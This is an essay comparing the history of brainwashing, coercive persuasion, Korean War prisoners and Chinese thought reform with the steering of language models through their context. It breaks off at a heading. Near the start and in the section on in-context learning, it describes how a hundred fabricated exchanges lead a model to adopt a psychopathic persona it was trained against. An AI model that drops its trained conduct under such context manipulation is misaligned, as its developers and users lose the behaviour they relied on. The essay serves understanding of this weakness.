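# Brainwashing, coercive persuasion and the Patty Hearst defense as analogies for sustained manipulation of an AI model's context

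## What brainwashing means, and what it means to steer a model through its context

Brainwashing is the popular word for changing a person's beliefs by coercion. It came into wide use in English in 1950, in the first months of the Korean War, and people have since applied it to everything from Chinese prisons to ordinary voting habits. A related worry has grown about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a user can move a model away from the conduct its developer trained into it using only text.

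The student in this example is a composite, but the American social psychologist Edgar Schein reported every element of his story from Chinese prisons in *Brainwashing* (1960). In 1951 the Chinese authorities arrest an American student in Peking, tell him he is a criminal and leave him to work out what his crime was. He shares a cell with several Chinese prisoners who are further along in their own reform and see it as their duty to help him with his. They study lectures and texts together and criticise one another, and his cellmates accept only a sincere confession from him. This goes on day and night for months. Eventually he comes to see that his letters about a trip through farm country might have been useful to American intelligence. He confesses to spying, and after his release he still says he was guilty.

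Suppose a developer has trained a language model not to talk like a psychopath. Someone then gives the model a text of a hundred short exchanges. In each, a user asks whether the assistant would say a certain statement, and the assistant answers as a psychopath would. The text ends with one more question, and the model answers it as a psychopath would too. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) ran experiments of this form on small models in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, and the models adopted the new pattern within 128 exchanges.

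Nobody threatened the model or kept it awake, and the whole process took seconds. But in each case, somebody controlled a long stretch of what the target took in, and the target's conduct moved in the direction the material pointed.

### Where the word came from

The Chinese phrase *xinao* (*hsi nao* in older spelling) means "to wash the brain", and it was first used approvingly. *China and the Political Myth of ‘Brainwashing’*, by the legal scholar Ryan Mitchell (Made in China Journal, 2019), traces its early history. After Japan defeated China in 1895, reformers wanted their countrymen to give up old ways of thinking and adopt modern science and politics. The essayist Li Shiji wrote in 1899 that the reformers must wash the filth of millennia out of the nation's brains. In a 1904 science fiction story, the heroine opens "brain-washing institutes" to wake the Chinese into political modernity.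 Writers had adapted the phrase from a much older one, *xixin*, "to wash the heart", which Confucians, Buddhists and Daoists all used for moral self-correction. Replacing the heart with the brain made the phrase sound modern, because the idea that people think with their brains was part of the new learning.

So the washing was at first an education that people sought for themselves or wanted for their country. Language Log's *The conceptual origins of "brainwashing"* is about a 2025 study of the phrase by the sinologist Wolfgang Behr. Behr asks when the cleansing stopped being done by the person who wanted to improve and began to be done by an outside power with the means to coerce.

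The American journalist Edward Hunter introduced the coercive sense of the word into English. On 24 September 1950 he published an article in a Miami newspaper about "brain-washing" tactics that he claimed were forcing Chinese people into the Communist Party, and a book followed in 1951. Hunter had worked in wartime intelligence, and in *Brainwashing*, a short history of the idea, the sociologist of religion Introvigne describes him as a CIA agent who used journalism as a cover. Hunter later told a congressional committee that he had been the first to write the word in any language, but the Chinese texts of 1899 and 1904 show that he was not. In *The history of brainwashing*, the historian Daniel Pick more accurately credits him with popularising it. Pick also points out that Hunter explained little about how brainwashing worked. He relied on imagery instead, calling the process "more akin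 to witchcraft with its incantations, trances, poisons and potions".

The images caught on anyway. By 1953 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, was comparing the brain under Communist influence to a phonograph playing a disc that somebody else had put on. The new sense of the word caused some amusement in China, where a senior Party official called it "an American expression" in 1965.

The Chinese Communists ran a programme that they called thought reform, or ideological remolding. It used confession, criticism and group study to remake a person's outlook, and it reached villages, schools and factories as well as prisons. Mitchell presents evidence in the Made in China Journal that through the late 1940s the phrase *xinao* conveyed a vague sense of political awakening and did not name a particular practice, but Western writers of the 1950s generally took it to be a name for thought reform.

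### Coercive persuasion

In 1953 Schein, then an Army psychologist, interviewed American prisoners on their way home from Korea. Later in the decade he and two collaborators at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied a much smaller group, American civilians who had been imprisoned on the Chinese mainland. *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) explains why they gave up the word "brainwashing". In semi-technical use it had come to mean a scientific programme for breaking a prisoner's mind and replacing old beliefs with new ones, and this did not match what the prisoners had experienced.

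Schein and his co-authors' own term, "coercive persuasion," describes the persuasion of someone who is unable to leave the situation. The prisoners were confined and so could not avoid the argument. They "were coerced into allowing themselves to be persuaded." The persuasion was unusually intense and long, with a real clash of beliefs on both sides. Schein and his co-authors also insisted that the process was understandable in ordinary terms and that the people who went through it were not broken or psychotic, either during imprisonment or afterwards.

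The rival picture drew much of its authority from the name of Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist who trained dogs to salivate at a signal by pairing it with food. The reasoning was roughly that Soviet psychologists revered Pavlov and the Chinese Communists had learned from the Soviets, so brainwashing must be applied Pavlov, a conditioning technique that no prisoner could withstand. Schein doubted even the first premise. He wrote that there was some evidence that the reverence had peaked in Stalin's later years and that Soviet psychologists had steadily lost interest in Pavlov after Stalin died in 1953. They still often found it expedient to praise Pavlov, or to use his vocabulary for work only remotely connected with his, and this gave the impression that his influence was still growing. Soviet and Chinese methods also differed enough that it is hard to see one laboratory technique behind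 both. Soviet interrogators isolated a prisoner, got a confession for use at a public trial, and then disposed of him, while the Chinese surrounded a prisoner with company and treated the confession as a step in his rehabilitation. Schein and colleagues reported that nobody had found evidence of a link to Pavlov in either case.

The CIA's anonymous *Book Review of Coercive Persuasion by Edgar H. Schein*, written for intelligence officers, also calls "brainwashing" a misnomer and finds no evidence that psychologists, psychiatrists or other scientists played a significant part in designing the methods. The reviewer thought the methods had developed piecemeal from police procedure and the military and political needs of the two parties. The review deserves some weight because its conclusions went against the CIA's interest. According to Introvigne, the agency had spent years publicising Communist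 mind control and had come to believe its own publicity enough to attempt its own version, MK-ULTRA, with inconclusive results.

Schein concluded that the methods were "not diabolical, new, or irresistible", which is not a claim that they were weak. In the same work he wrote that the unanimous view of several companions is virtually impossible to resist psychologically. This is hard to reconcile with his conclusion unless the force of the methods depends on circumstances. That seems to have been his view, since he held that lasting change was rare and required both a well-run prison and a prisoner already disposed to change. The evidence is also thin. The MIT group interviewed fifteen people, not chosen to be representative, three to five years after the events, and asked readers to treat its conclusions as hypotheses.

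A more radical objection is that brainwashing theories are circular. Introvigne reports that most scholars of new religions reject them for this reason. Opponents of a sect conclude that it brainwashes its members because nobody in their right mind would believe its teachings, and then conclude that it is a cult because it brainwashes. Introvigne counts "coercive persuasion" among the euphemisms for the same idea. The objection is a good one against loose uses of the term. It has much less force against the term as Schein defined it, because an observer can establish that people were locked in without judging their beliefs. The circularity is even easier to avoid with a language model, because an experimenter has the full text that steered it and can run the same model without that text and compare the results.

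### Compliance and conversion

Pressure can produce compliance or conversion, and much of the confusion about brainwashing comes from failing to distinguish them. Compliance is doing or saying what the persuader wants without coming to believe it. An office worker who thinks the dress code is silly, for example, may wear a tie only while the manager is in the building. Conversion is coming to hold the new belief, so that it lasts after the pressure ends. A student who moves in with vegetarians may at first avoid meat to keep the peace, then come to think that eating it is wrong, and still refuse it years after moving out.

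While the pressure is on, a person who only complies may behave the same as one who has converted, whether in an office or a prison camp. Most of the American prisoners in Korea who signed peace petitions for their captors had only complied, and hardly any had converted. Schein and colleagues remark that if brainwashing means a genuine, extensive and lasting change of belief in someone who resists it, only the few civilians from the mainland prisons count.

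The test of whether a prisoner has been converted is whether the new belief lasts once the pressure ends, but the result is not always clear. Schein describes several Americans who came out of China professing their guilt and some time later, at home, wondered how they could ever have believed it. He did not think they were pretending when they crossed into Hong Kong. There is no sharp cutoff for how long a belief must last after release to count as a conversion.

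### Weights, context and in-context learning

Given a stretch of text, a language model calculates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The calculation depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, has about eight billion of them. During training, the developer's software adjusts the weights a little at a time, first so that the model predicts ordinary text well and then so that it behaves as the developer wants, for instance by declining to help with crimes. When training ends, the developer fixes the weights, which then determine how the model responds to any text.

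A model's context is all the text it is given when it answers. In a chat, this normally means standing instructions from the company, everything the user has typed, and the model's earlier replies. The model has no other record of the conversation. At each turn, the software supplies the text so far, and the model calculates its next reply from that text and its weights.

Changing the context can change a model's replies a great deal. Suppose somebody labels a few dozen sentences of financial news as "positive", "neutral" or "negative", but scrambles the meanings so that good news always gets the wrong label. If those examples are in the context, followed by a new sentence, a capable model will learn the scrambled labels and apply them. Bigelow and colleagues included a task like this. Such a change is called in-context learning, because the model's responses change with its context while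 its weights stay the same. A steered model is one whose behavior somebody has moved away from its default by sustained manipulation of the context.

A conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so a new one starts from the same weights. The scrambled code and the hundred psychopathic answers are no longer in the context, so their effect is gone too. The nearest human parallel is a man who wakes every morning with no memory of the day before. However, some chatbots keep notes on past conversations and insert them into later ones. An influence can then carry over, but only as text, and deleting the notes removes it. A developer may also train the model further on old conversations, which does change the weights.

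In-context learning on its own never amounts to conversion, then, if conversion has to last after the pressure ends. But it may not be compliance either. The office worker in the tie has a private opinion about ties, and we would need evidence to tell whether a steered model has anything similar. When Bigelow and colleagues refer to a model's "belief", they mean a probability that measures how strongly the context and the model's starting tendencies together favour one pattern of response, such as the psychopathic persona, over its alternatives. This probability can move from one extreme to the other within a single conversation without affecting the next.

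### The legal terms

The legal terms for judging people who do wrong under pressure vary somewhat between jurisdictions, but their outlines are common. *Mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind", is the mental state, such as intent, that a crime requires. A traveller who takes a stranger's suitcase believing it is his own commits no theft, because he does not intend to steal. An excuse is a defense that admits the act was wrong but denies that the actor is to blame. Duress is the excuse that the accused acted under an immediate threat of death or serious injury, like a taxi driver who drives robbers away from a bank because one is holding a gun to his head. Insanity is the excuse that a mental disease or defect kept the accused from understanding what he was doing, or that it was wrong. Some jurisdictions also accept that it kept him from controlling himself.

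These categories deal well enough with many cases of compliance, but conversion is harder. Someone who commits a crime because he has truly taken on his captors' beliefs intends the crime, so *mens rea* is present. He may not be under threat at the time, and if Schein and his co-authors were right that their subjects were not psychotic, an insanity plea will not help him much either. This became a practical problem in 1976, when Patty Hearst's lawyers used the research on prisoners to defend her against a bank robbery charge.

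The human cases and the experiments on models both bear on two questions: how well people and models resist this kind of pressure, and whether the conduct it produces counts as the actor's own. Answering one question does not answer the other. A teenager who starts shoplifting after a week with new friends has resisted very little, but most of us would still say the thefts are his. A prisoner may resist for three years and then sign a statement that nobody would call his own.

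## American prisoners of war in Korea

Much of the evidence on how well people resist this kind of pressure comes from the Korean War. *The Code of Conduct* (Wolters, 1971), an Air Force officer's thesis on the rules for American prisoners, reports that Chinese and North Korean forces captured 7,190 American servicemen, of whom 2,730 died in captivity. Most of the roughly 4,460 survivors lived through two years or more of attempted indoctrination. Twenty-one survivors, or about one in two hundred, refused to go home when the war ended.

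Many more than 21 prisoners had done something for their captors, such as signing a peace petition or making a radio broadcast. Americans spent the next decade arguing about how many had done so and whether they should be ashamed of it.

### How the researchers gathered the evidence

The two sides exchanged prisoners in 1953 in two operations, Little Switch and Big Switch, and *Initial Psychiatric Findings of Recently Repatriated Prisoners of War* covers both. By then American officials feared that the Chinese had won over many soldiers, because they had heard prisoners broadcasting propaganda and had seen their letters. The military sent intelligence officers, psychiatrists and psychologists to Tokyo, to the Korean port of Inchon and onto the ships that carried the men home. As Schein and colleagues describe it, the plan was to interview and test every returning prisoner and have a psychiatrist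 see him before he reached the United States. Schein had come to give psychological tests, but there was little time for them, so he asked the men how the camps had worked. In 1954 the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton published "Home by Ship", an account of how the returning men reacted.

Longer studies followed. Schein and several colleagues tested repatriates and in 1957 published a comparison of collaborators with resisters. Julius Segal studied the Army's prisoners under a government contract, and the Air Force interviewed its own men at length.

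All of this evidence comes from what the men said afterwards, in some cases to a team that included intelligence officers. A soldier who had signed a petition had good reason to say that he did it to survive and never believed it, so the interviews may have made conversion look rarer than it was. The men's choices once they were free are better evidence, and they also suggest that conversion was rare, since more than 99 percent of the survivors chose to go home. These choices aren't conclusive either, because a convert might also want to see his family, or might think he could do more for Communism in America.

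### The camp programme

Early in the war, American soldiers expected the North Koreans to torture, abandon or kill anyone they captured, and Schein notes that later studies of atrocities supported this fear. Chinese captors instead greeted prisoners with an outstretched hand and congratulated them in broken English on their liberation. They then gathered the prisoners and explained their "lenient policy". They said they regarded a prisoner as a misguided man whom capitalists had tricked into fighting, not as an enemy. They would treat him as a brother if he studied the Communist view and showed his sincerity by cooperating, but he could expect harsh treatment and permanent imprisonment if he refused. Many of the men had no clear idea why they were in Korea, so they were willing at first to listen to talk of peace.

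Most American prisoners in Korea were captured in the winter of 1950–51, before the Chinese had proper camps. According to Schein, hunger, cold, illness and untreated wounds killed more than 40 percent within six months. Wolters gives 38 percent for the whole war, perhaps lower because Schein had the men of that first winter in mind. In the Second World War, 11 percent of American prisoners died. The Chinese were sympathetic throughout and blamed the shortages on United Nations bombing, which made it hard for the prisoners to unite in hating them. They also offered more food and medicine to men who cooperated.

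In the spring of 1951 the Chinese moved the survivors to permanent camps along the Yalu River. Food, shelter and medical care improved sharply, and the captors turned their attention to the prisoners' ties with one another. They separated the officers from the other men, and later the non-commissioned officers as well. This left squads under the lowest-ranking soldiers or men willing to cooperate. The Chinese justified this by saying that military rank meant nothing under Communism. They usually found and removed any new leader who emerged.

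Even where officers and men were still together, the Chinese could set them against each other. They would threaten to punish the whole group unless the senior officer signed a peace petition and ordered his troops to sign it. If he tried to negotiate a compromise to keep his men alive, they often saw him as a collaborator and stopped obeying him.

The Chinese also banned any activity the prisoners organised themselves, including religious services. They recruited informers and often let prisoners know that their most private conversations had been overheard, so no man could be sure he could trust even his best friend. During an interrogation, a man might see military information that a fellow prisoner had written out. He usually didn't know that the other man might only have agreed to copy it from a manual the Chinese already had.

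The camp libraries held only pro-Communist books. The Chinese delivered a letter from home only if it was innocuous or contained bad news. When a prisoner asked about his mail, they usually told him that none had come and suggested that his family had abandoned him. His own letters went out only if he included peace propaganda.

The Chinese made use of small concessions, such as a sentence about peace in a letter home. Global Dashboard, a blog, describes a typical sequence. A prisoner would first admit that America had faults, as most people would about their own country. He would then write out and sign a list of the faults, and later present his views to a discussion group or in a radio broadcast. The blog quotes Schein's judgement that only a few men avoided collaboration altogether, and that most did things that seemed trivial to them but that the Chinese could use to their advantage.

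In *Roles—Not Rules—for the POW*, a paper on preparing soldiers for captivity, Schein (1963) explains that guilt was part of what moved a man from one step to the next. A soldier who believes he must tell the enemy nothing except his name, rank and serial number can't keep to this for three years, because the guards will also ask him which work detail he wants and whether he would like more bean paste. Once he answers, he has broken a rule in his own eyes. His captors can then point out that he is already in trouble at home and might as well collaborate further. Schein thought this could help explain some of the dramatic defections.

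Public self-criticism was another small concession. The Chinese had most men sign a long list of camp rules on arrival. Months later, they might accuse a man of a serious crime for something like spitting in a forbidden place, and demand that he confess in front of his company. The man usually used enough American slang to mock the procedure, but watching him humiliate himself still affected the other prisoners.

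The formal teaching was the weakest part of the programme. Prisoners had to attend daily lectures and then discuss the conclusions in groups monitored by a Chinese official or a cooperative prisoner. One lecturer told the Americans that very few of them owned cars. The appeal to peace worked better than the rest, and many men signed petitions or served on peace committees. The Chinese also made most prisoners write autobiographies, and told each man that the system he grew up under was to blame for his misfortunes. Schein reports that this explanation appealed to drifters, malcontents and men who had joined the Army after failing at other careers.

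The Chinese reinforced this with rewards and punishments. A cooperative man got extra food, fresh fruit or cigarettes. The camp newspapers gave food as a prize for essays, and the most pro-Communist essay always won. Men the Chinese considered "progressives" got a peace dove to wear in the lapel, freedom of movement and, more importantly in Schein's view, the chance to have real relationships again. A man who resisted lost food, medicine and privileges. If he kept resisting, the Chinese sent him to a separate compound for "reactionaries", usually to do hard labour. They also threatened men with death or with never going home, and occasionally staged mock executions.

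Most men responded by withdrawing. They cooperated enough to survive, tried not to help the propaganda effort, and stopped confiding in anyone. Psychologists who tested them after release found them emotionally constricted and unwilling to get involved with others, and some took months to feel comfortable in close relationships again. The isolation also damaged their judgement, because a man who couldn't ask a friend whether signing something was a bad idea was more likely to sign it. Schein believed that much of the collaboration was unwitting or came from poor foresight.

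On the mainland, the Chinese surrounded a prisoner with cellmates who were trying to change his mind. In Korea, they mostly broke up the group he already belonged to, which made him easier to control but gave him no particular reason to believe what the lecturers told him. This makes it less surprising that so few of the men converted.

### False confessions from airmen

The camps were most notorious for the germ warfare confessions. *On 'modified human agents'*, a history of the neuroscientist John Lilly's work, recounts that Colonel Frank Schwable and 35 other captured airmen publicly confessed in 1952 to waging such warfare against North Korea. The Chinese forced several of the men who had confessed to tour the camps and lecture on what they had supposedly done. According to Schein, these lectures usually made a big impression.

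Biderman studied the returned airmen for the Air Force, and his *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War* is the best account of how interrogators obtained such confessions. The Chinese returned 235 Air Force men after the armistice, and interrogators had tried to extort false confessions from about half of them. Biderman's main finding was that the methods were neither new nor spectacular, since police and inquisitors had used them for centuries. Audiences often didn't believe him and asked whether he had missed something.

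Biderman thought the interrogators had to make the prisoner willing to comply and teach him what complying involved. The two tasks went on together in practice, but they worked quite differently. He listed eight methods for the first task.

| Method | What the captors did | Effect, in Biderman's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Kept a man alone, or cut off a small group | Removed social support and made him depend on the interrogator |
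| Monopolisation of perception | Used bare cells, darkness or bright light, monotonous food | Fixed his attention on his predicament |
| Exhaustion | Withheld food and sleep, prolonged interrogations | Weakened his ability to resist |
| Threats | Threatened death, endless isolation or harm to his family | Caused anxiety and despair |
| Occasional indulgences | Gave favours and rewarded partial compliance | Gave him a reason to comply and kept him from getting used to hardship |
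| Shows of total power and knowledge | Took his cooperation for granted | Made resistance seem futile |
| Degradation | Kept him filthy, insulted him, denied him privacy | Made resisting seem worse for his self-esteem than giving in |
| Trivial demands | Enforced minute rules, made him write | Built a habit of compliance |

Biderman deliberately left torture off the list. Many airmen suffered physical violence, but interrogators rarely used it as part of a systematic effort to get a confession. When they did, the effort was particularly likely to fail completely. This suggests that violence is counterproductive but doesn't prove it, because interrogators may have been more likely to hit men who were already refusing. The fear of violence did seem to help the interrogators.

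The exception was a form of torture in which nobody touched the prisoner. The interrogator ordered him to stand or sit at attention for a very long time, in one case day and night for a week with only brief breaks. Men who went through it said nothing could be more excruciating. The immediate source of the pain was the prisoner's own effort to stay upright, so he used up his will struggling with himself rather than with the interrogator, as he would have during a beating. As long as he stood, he was also assuming that the interrogator could do something worse to him, which was often untrue. If he was later released, he could truthfully tell reporters that no one had laid a hand on him.

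Teaching the prisoner what to confess took longer, in one case two years. The interrogators wanted more than a signed statement that he had committed a crime on a certain date. He had to describe the invented crime in detail and present it as part of a larger conspiracy, then repent and thank his captors for his new political convictions. They seldom told him this directly. He had to guess what the crime was and build a story out of irrelevant events in his own life, and the story had to match both the captors' picture of the United States and whatever the other prisoners were making up.

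Because the Chinese interrogators did not state their demands, some prisoners who seemed to be resisting simply hadn't worked out what the interrogator wanted. Others felt satisfaction when they finally did, because they had achieved little else in months. The North Koreans, who had not yet learned this method, got false confessions out of airmen more quickly and with less effort. Biderman thought the Chinese could have done the same by stating their demands, and that the ideological ranting they insisted on made the confessions less useful as propaganda.

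Only a few airmen got the full treatment, and none of them ever behaved entirely like a repentant criminal. Complete refusal occurred only in the early stages, or where the interrogators were unskilled or gave up quickly. Everyone else complied in part. A man might write a confession full of deliberate contradictions, write a good one and refuse to sign it, or alternately confess and retract. Another might agree that his bombing had "objectively" been a crime while insisting that he meant no harm.

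For this reason Biderman would not give a simple count of the men who confessed and the men who resisted. He wrote that one could truthfully say that all of them resisted or that all of them complied, depending on where one drew the line, though almost all of them resisted more than they complied. If the 36 public confessions came mostly from the 118 or so airmen who faced this pressure, fewer than a third of those airmen confessed publicly. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different sources and may not cover the same men.

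### How many collaborated, and which ones

The same difficulty affects the figures for all American prisoners. Schein reports estimates that 10 to 70 percent committed at least one act of collaboration, depending on the criterion. Wolters says that nearly a third collaborated as informers or propagandists, and that 192 of the men who returned, about 4 percent, could be charged with serious offenses against fellow prisoners or the United States. Counting only those who refused to go home gives a figure of half a percent.

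These figures are compatible because they measure different things. A prisoner who put a line about peace in a letter so that the letter would reach his wife collaborated under the widest definition, but would not appear in the narrower counts. Schein thought the statistics were close to meaningless as a measure of disloyalty, because the men often could not tell what would count as collaboration. The statistics do show that the Chinese got a lot of propaganda from the prisoners.

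Wolters's thesis divides the Army prisoners into resisters, participators and middlemen. This is more useful than a single percentage because it distinguishes the middlemen, a large group who went along with some demands and dodged others. Schein describes men who had withdrawn into themselves and were trying to get through the day, and most of them seem to belong in this group.

It is harder to say who gives in. Schein's remarks about drifters and malcontents suggest that a man was more open to the Chinese message if he had little to be loyal to at home, and Schein thought the status of a "progressive" could mean a lot to someone who had never had any status. He was explaining why certain rewards appealed to such men, and did not claim that they always collaborated. Wolters concluded that cruel treatment and psychological pressure sometimes forced men to collaborate regardless of their values,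 background or character. *An Annotated Bibliography on Prisoner Interrogation, Compliance and Resistance* (Bureau of Social Science Research, 1963) summarises Biderman's idea that Americans may have resisted indoctrination so well because they were suspicious of ideology in general. If so, better arguments might not have made the camp lectures any more effective.

The most common explanation of resistance is that the men supported one another, and later writers usually cite the 1957 comparison of collaborators and resisters for this. Some men crossed their fingers during public confessions so that the others would know not to take the confessions seriously. Schein wrote in 1963 that prisoners also gained a sense of solidarity from using American slang that the Chinese couldn't follow. He had also learned from studies of civilian prisons how much tapping messages through the walls meant to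 inmates. He concluded that men in separate cells can still be a group if each man knows the others care about what he does. This fits the effort that the Chinese put into breaking up groups. Because some of the resistance came from this mutual support, the low rate of conversion isn't a measure of how strong-willed individual Americans were.

### The Kinkead dispute

Many Americans took a much harsher view. In 1957 the journalist Eugene Kinkead published a long article in the *New Yorker*, which he expanded two years later into a book, *In Every War but One*. According to the Bureau of Social Science Research's summary, he blamed the prisoners' compliance on defects in American civilian and military institutions, not on brainwashing. He also published a magazine article in 1959 titled "Have We Let Our Sons Down?"

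Biderman replied in 1963 with *March to Calumny*. According to *Collaboration in Korea*, Time's review of the book, he argued that the prisoners had behaved about as well as prisoners generally have in any time or place. He also accused certain military officials of releasing grossly exaggerated estimates of collaboration to prove that the Army needed more discipline.

Kinkead and Biderman disagreed about whether the prisoners' conduct was unusual. Kinkead thought it was and looked for the cause in American society. Biderman thought it wasn't, and if he was right, there was no need to look for a cause there. Their dispute wasn't about brainwashing, since neither man believed that the Chinese had a secret weapon.

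Comparisons with prisoners in other wars mostly support Biderman. Wolters notes that many German prisoners collaborated with the Soviets in the Second World War, and some went on to indoctrination schools. The Bureau's bibliography lists a memoir by a former American interrogator about how thoroughly Japanese prisoners complied with their American captors. Few people would attribute that compliance to soft living or a lack of discipline in Japan. Schein likewise said that historical data from all past wars show some collaboration, whatever the conditions.

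Critics also pointed to the lack of escapes. Wolters repeats the claim that no American escaped successfully, but this is wrong, since the same bibliography lists a Lieutenant Shadduck, who escaped unaided after 34 days as a prisoner in North Korea. Escapes were still rare. Schein explained that the camps were isolated, that Westerners were easy to spot among North Koreans, and that armistice talks were under way from 1951, which gave the men some reason to wait. He did think the prisoners were badly unprepared for political exploitation, but that is a criticism of their training and much milder than a charge of moral collapse.

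Biderman's case is weaker because he interviewed airmen, while most of the controversy was about ordinary soldiers in the Army camps. Good conduct by the airmen doesn't establish good conduct by the soldiers. Still, Kinkead needed to show that Americans in Korea did worse than other prisoners under similar pressure, and he couldn't do that with a raw count of collaborators, especially when the share may be anywhere from 10 to 70 percent.

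### Blame and punishment

The military did not treat pressure as a general excuse. Some returned prisoners faced charges, conviction and long prison sentences, as *Spotlight on History*, an article on the psychology of interrogation, notes. The duress defense fit poorly with most of what happened in the camps, because little of the pressure was an immediate threat. A mock execution might qualify, but a smaller ration or a vague threat of never going home probably would not, even though a year of such treatment can wear a man down.

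Official policy after the war was stricter still. The Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War, in *POW* (1955), proposed a code of conduct for future captives, and President Eisenhower proclaimed one that August. Its fifth article required a prisoner to give only his name, rank, service number and date of birth, to evade further questions to the utmost of his ability, and to make no disloyal statements. The committee held that a man with proper patriotism, education and strength of will should be able to withstand the pressure. A 1964 Defense Department directive added that a prisoner remained totally responsible for his answers even when he was unable to resist giving them. Wolters concluded that these rules were never realistic for prisoners who suffered cruel treatment.

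In 1955 an American admiral, D. V. Gallery, proposed that soldiers confess to anything their captors wanted, and that the United States announce this policy to the world so that nobody would believe the confessions. Schein also favored a public announcement, in which the government would say that it expected some confessions and did not consider the men disloyal. But he thought that an order to confess freely would fail in the camps. The interrogators wanted sincerity and kept asking for details, so a man who told them whatever they liked would soon be in trouble. The Chinese had punished some prisoners more severely for false confessions than for any other breach of camp rules.

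Schein wanted the military to stop expecting complete resistance and to punish only men who had willfully hurt fellow prisoners. Under this rule, a man would not be punished for signing a petition, though he might be for informing on other prisoners. A court could apply the rule without deciding whether a man had been converted, because it depends on what he did to others.

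## Thought reform in Chinese prisons and colleges

The soldiers in Korea got a diluted version of thought reform. The Chinese Communists had designed the full programme for their own people, but also used it on some Westerners they imprisoned on the mainland. For one to five years, these prisoners lived among people whose main task was to change their minds, and a few came out professing beliefs they had never held before. If coercion can convert people, there should be evidence of it among those who went through the full programme.

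### Lifton's interviews

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who would later testify for Patty Hearst, planned a brief stop in Hong Kong in January 1954 on his way home from Japan, but stayed seventeen months. *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (Lifton, 1961) describes his interviews there with forty people. Twenty-five were Western civilians who had gone through thought reform in prison, and fifteen were Chinese intellectuals who had gone through it in universities or "revolutionary colleges". More than half of the Westerners were missionaries, nearly all of them Catholic priests, and only five were American.

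Lifton met many of the Westerners within days of their release and spent fifteen to twenty hours with each on average. The timing was an advantage, because when he visited some of them again years later, he found that they had begun to reconstruct what had happened to them. The Chinese interviews were harder because he needed an interpreter for eleven of the fifteen, and because in the early sessions the interviewees tended to offer him the anti-Communist clichés they thought he wanted.

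Lifton's sample was small, and everyone in it had left China. This matters less for the Westerners, because the Chinese government timed their release more by diplomacy than by how far they had reformed. But most of the Chinese subjects had chosen to leave, often because they had reacted badly to thought reform. Intellectuals who welcomed it would probably have stayed, so the Chinese interviews can't show how often the programme worked. Lifton also discussed guilt and identity with subjects who were interested, and some of them may have picked up his way of describing what had happened to them.

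### The reform of Dr. Vincent

Lifton divides prison thought reform into twelve steps, and his fullest example is a French doctor he calls Charles Vincent. Vincent had practised in China for twenty years when five men with revolvers arrested him on a Shanghai street. They put him in an eight-by-twelve-foot cell with eight Chinese prisoners, who were all further along in their own reform and hoped to earn credit towards release by reforming him. In what they called "struggle", the cellmates sat him in the middle of the floor and took turns shouting that he was an imperialist and a spy.

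Lifton calls the first step the assault upon identity. Vincent, a successful man in his fifties, kept saying that he was a doctor, and his cellmates replied that his practice was a cover for spying. His first interrogation lasted ten hours. When he still claimed to be innocent, the judge ordered his hands cuffed behind his back and then his ankles chained. He became as dependent as a small child. He had to eat from his bowl with his mouth, and other prisoners had to open his trousers when he needed to urinate.

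After two days of this, Vincent invented an American spy ring and confessed to belonging to it, but he couldn't keep the details consistent and the judge rejected the story. He then tried to recount every conversation he'd had with friends in twenty years. He went eight days and nights without sleep. By the end, if the judge suggested that Vincent had passed on a hundred pieces of intelligence, he agreed. His captors also told him constantly that the government never arrested an innocent man, so his suffering must be his own fault. In Lifton's account, a prisoner at this stage feels guilty without knowing what he is guilty of.

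Next the officials had Vincent list and describe everyone he knew in China. Under pressure his descriptions turned into denunciations, and he began to hope that somebody would shoot him. Lifton calls the denunciations self-betrayal, because a man who has denounced his friends has less to go back to.

About two months after the arrest, the officials suddenly took off Vincent's chains, gave him a chair and let him sleep eight hours a night. The judge said the government regretted his difficulties and would soon release him if he confessed completely and worked hard at his reform. The officials had dropped none of their demands, but Vincent now had something to hope for and threw himself into the work. Three times he denied an accusation, and each time they put the chains back on for two or three days.

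He now had to learn to see his past from "the people's standpoint", which made no distinction between news, information and intelligence. He had once told an American journalist that he had seen the Communist army's horse-drawn artillery, which now counted as military espionage. Telling another man the price of shoes counted as economic espionage. Much of his confession now described real events, which made it easier to believe than the invented spy ring. It still contained falsehoods, such as a mission from an American military attaché.

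Group study took up ten to sixteen hours a day. The cellmates read Communist texts aloud, gave their opinions in turn and criticised one another's. They found political faults in the smallest things. If Vincent dropped a plate, they said he was wasting the people's money, and if he took up too much room in his sleep, they called it "imperialistic expansion". The instructors also used the prisoners' own ideals against them. One asked a priest whether he believed in serving others, then asked who had made his bed at the mission. The priest had to admit that a servant had. Lifton thought this was the most dangerous part of thought reform, because the guilt it aroused was partly deserved.

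After a year, the officials reduced Vincent's confession to eight crimes, and at moments he felt that he was a criminal. In the second year he added more, since a longer list showed that he trusted the people. By the third year he was teaching French to other prisoners and giving medical classes. He was a doctor again, but he now accepted his captors' account of his life. Lifton calls this a rebirth and says that it modifies the old self without replacing it. Vincent signed a final confession in front of film cameras, was sentenced to the three years he had already served, and within two days was on a ship to Hong Kong.

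Vincent told Lifton that he had come to believe what he was saying, but with "a special kind of belief". He was not entirely convinced, but he accepted it because every disagreement brought more trouble.

### The colleges

Schein describes courses of several months at the revolutionary universities, which trained future officials through small-group discussion, self-examination and confession. The students were not chained. Some had come because they were promised a bright future, and others had had little choice. By tradition, a Chinese son did not speak or write his father's name, but Wolters, summarising Lifton, reports that the final confession required a student to denounce his father, both as an individual and as a symbol of the exploiting classes.

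Faking agreement was hard because the members of a group came to know each other well and competed to uncover one another's real opinions. According to Schein, a student who knew he would have to accept the doctrine anyway became more likely to find something in it he liked.

Many people still seem to have faked belief. Defectors told interviewers that groups often took part without conviction, and when Mao invited criticism in his "Let 100 Flowers Bloom" speech, he got a burst of it. Others may have been somewhere between faking and lasting belief. Lifton (1968) recalled that his Chinese subjects had passed through a series of "identity fragments", combinations of belief and emotional involvement, and could readily give up each one for another. If he was right, a person can sincerely hold a belief and still drop it when his circumstances change.

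### Eight features of a totalist setting

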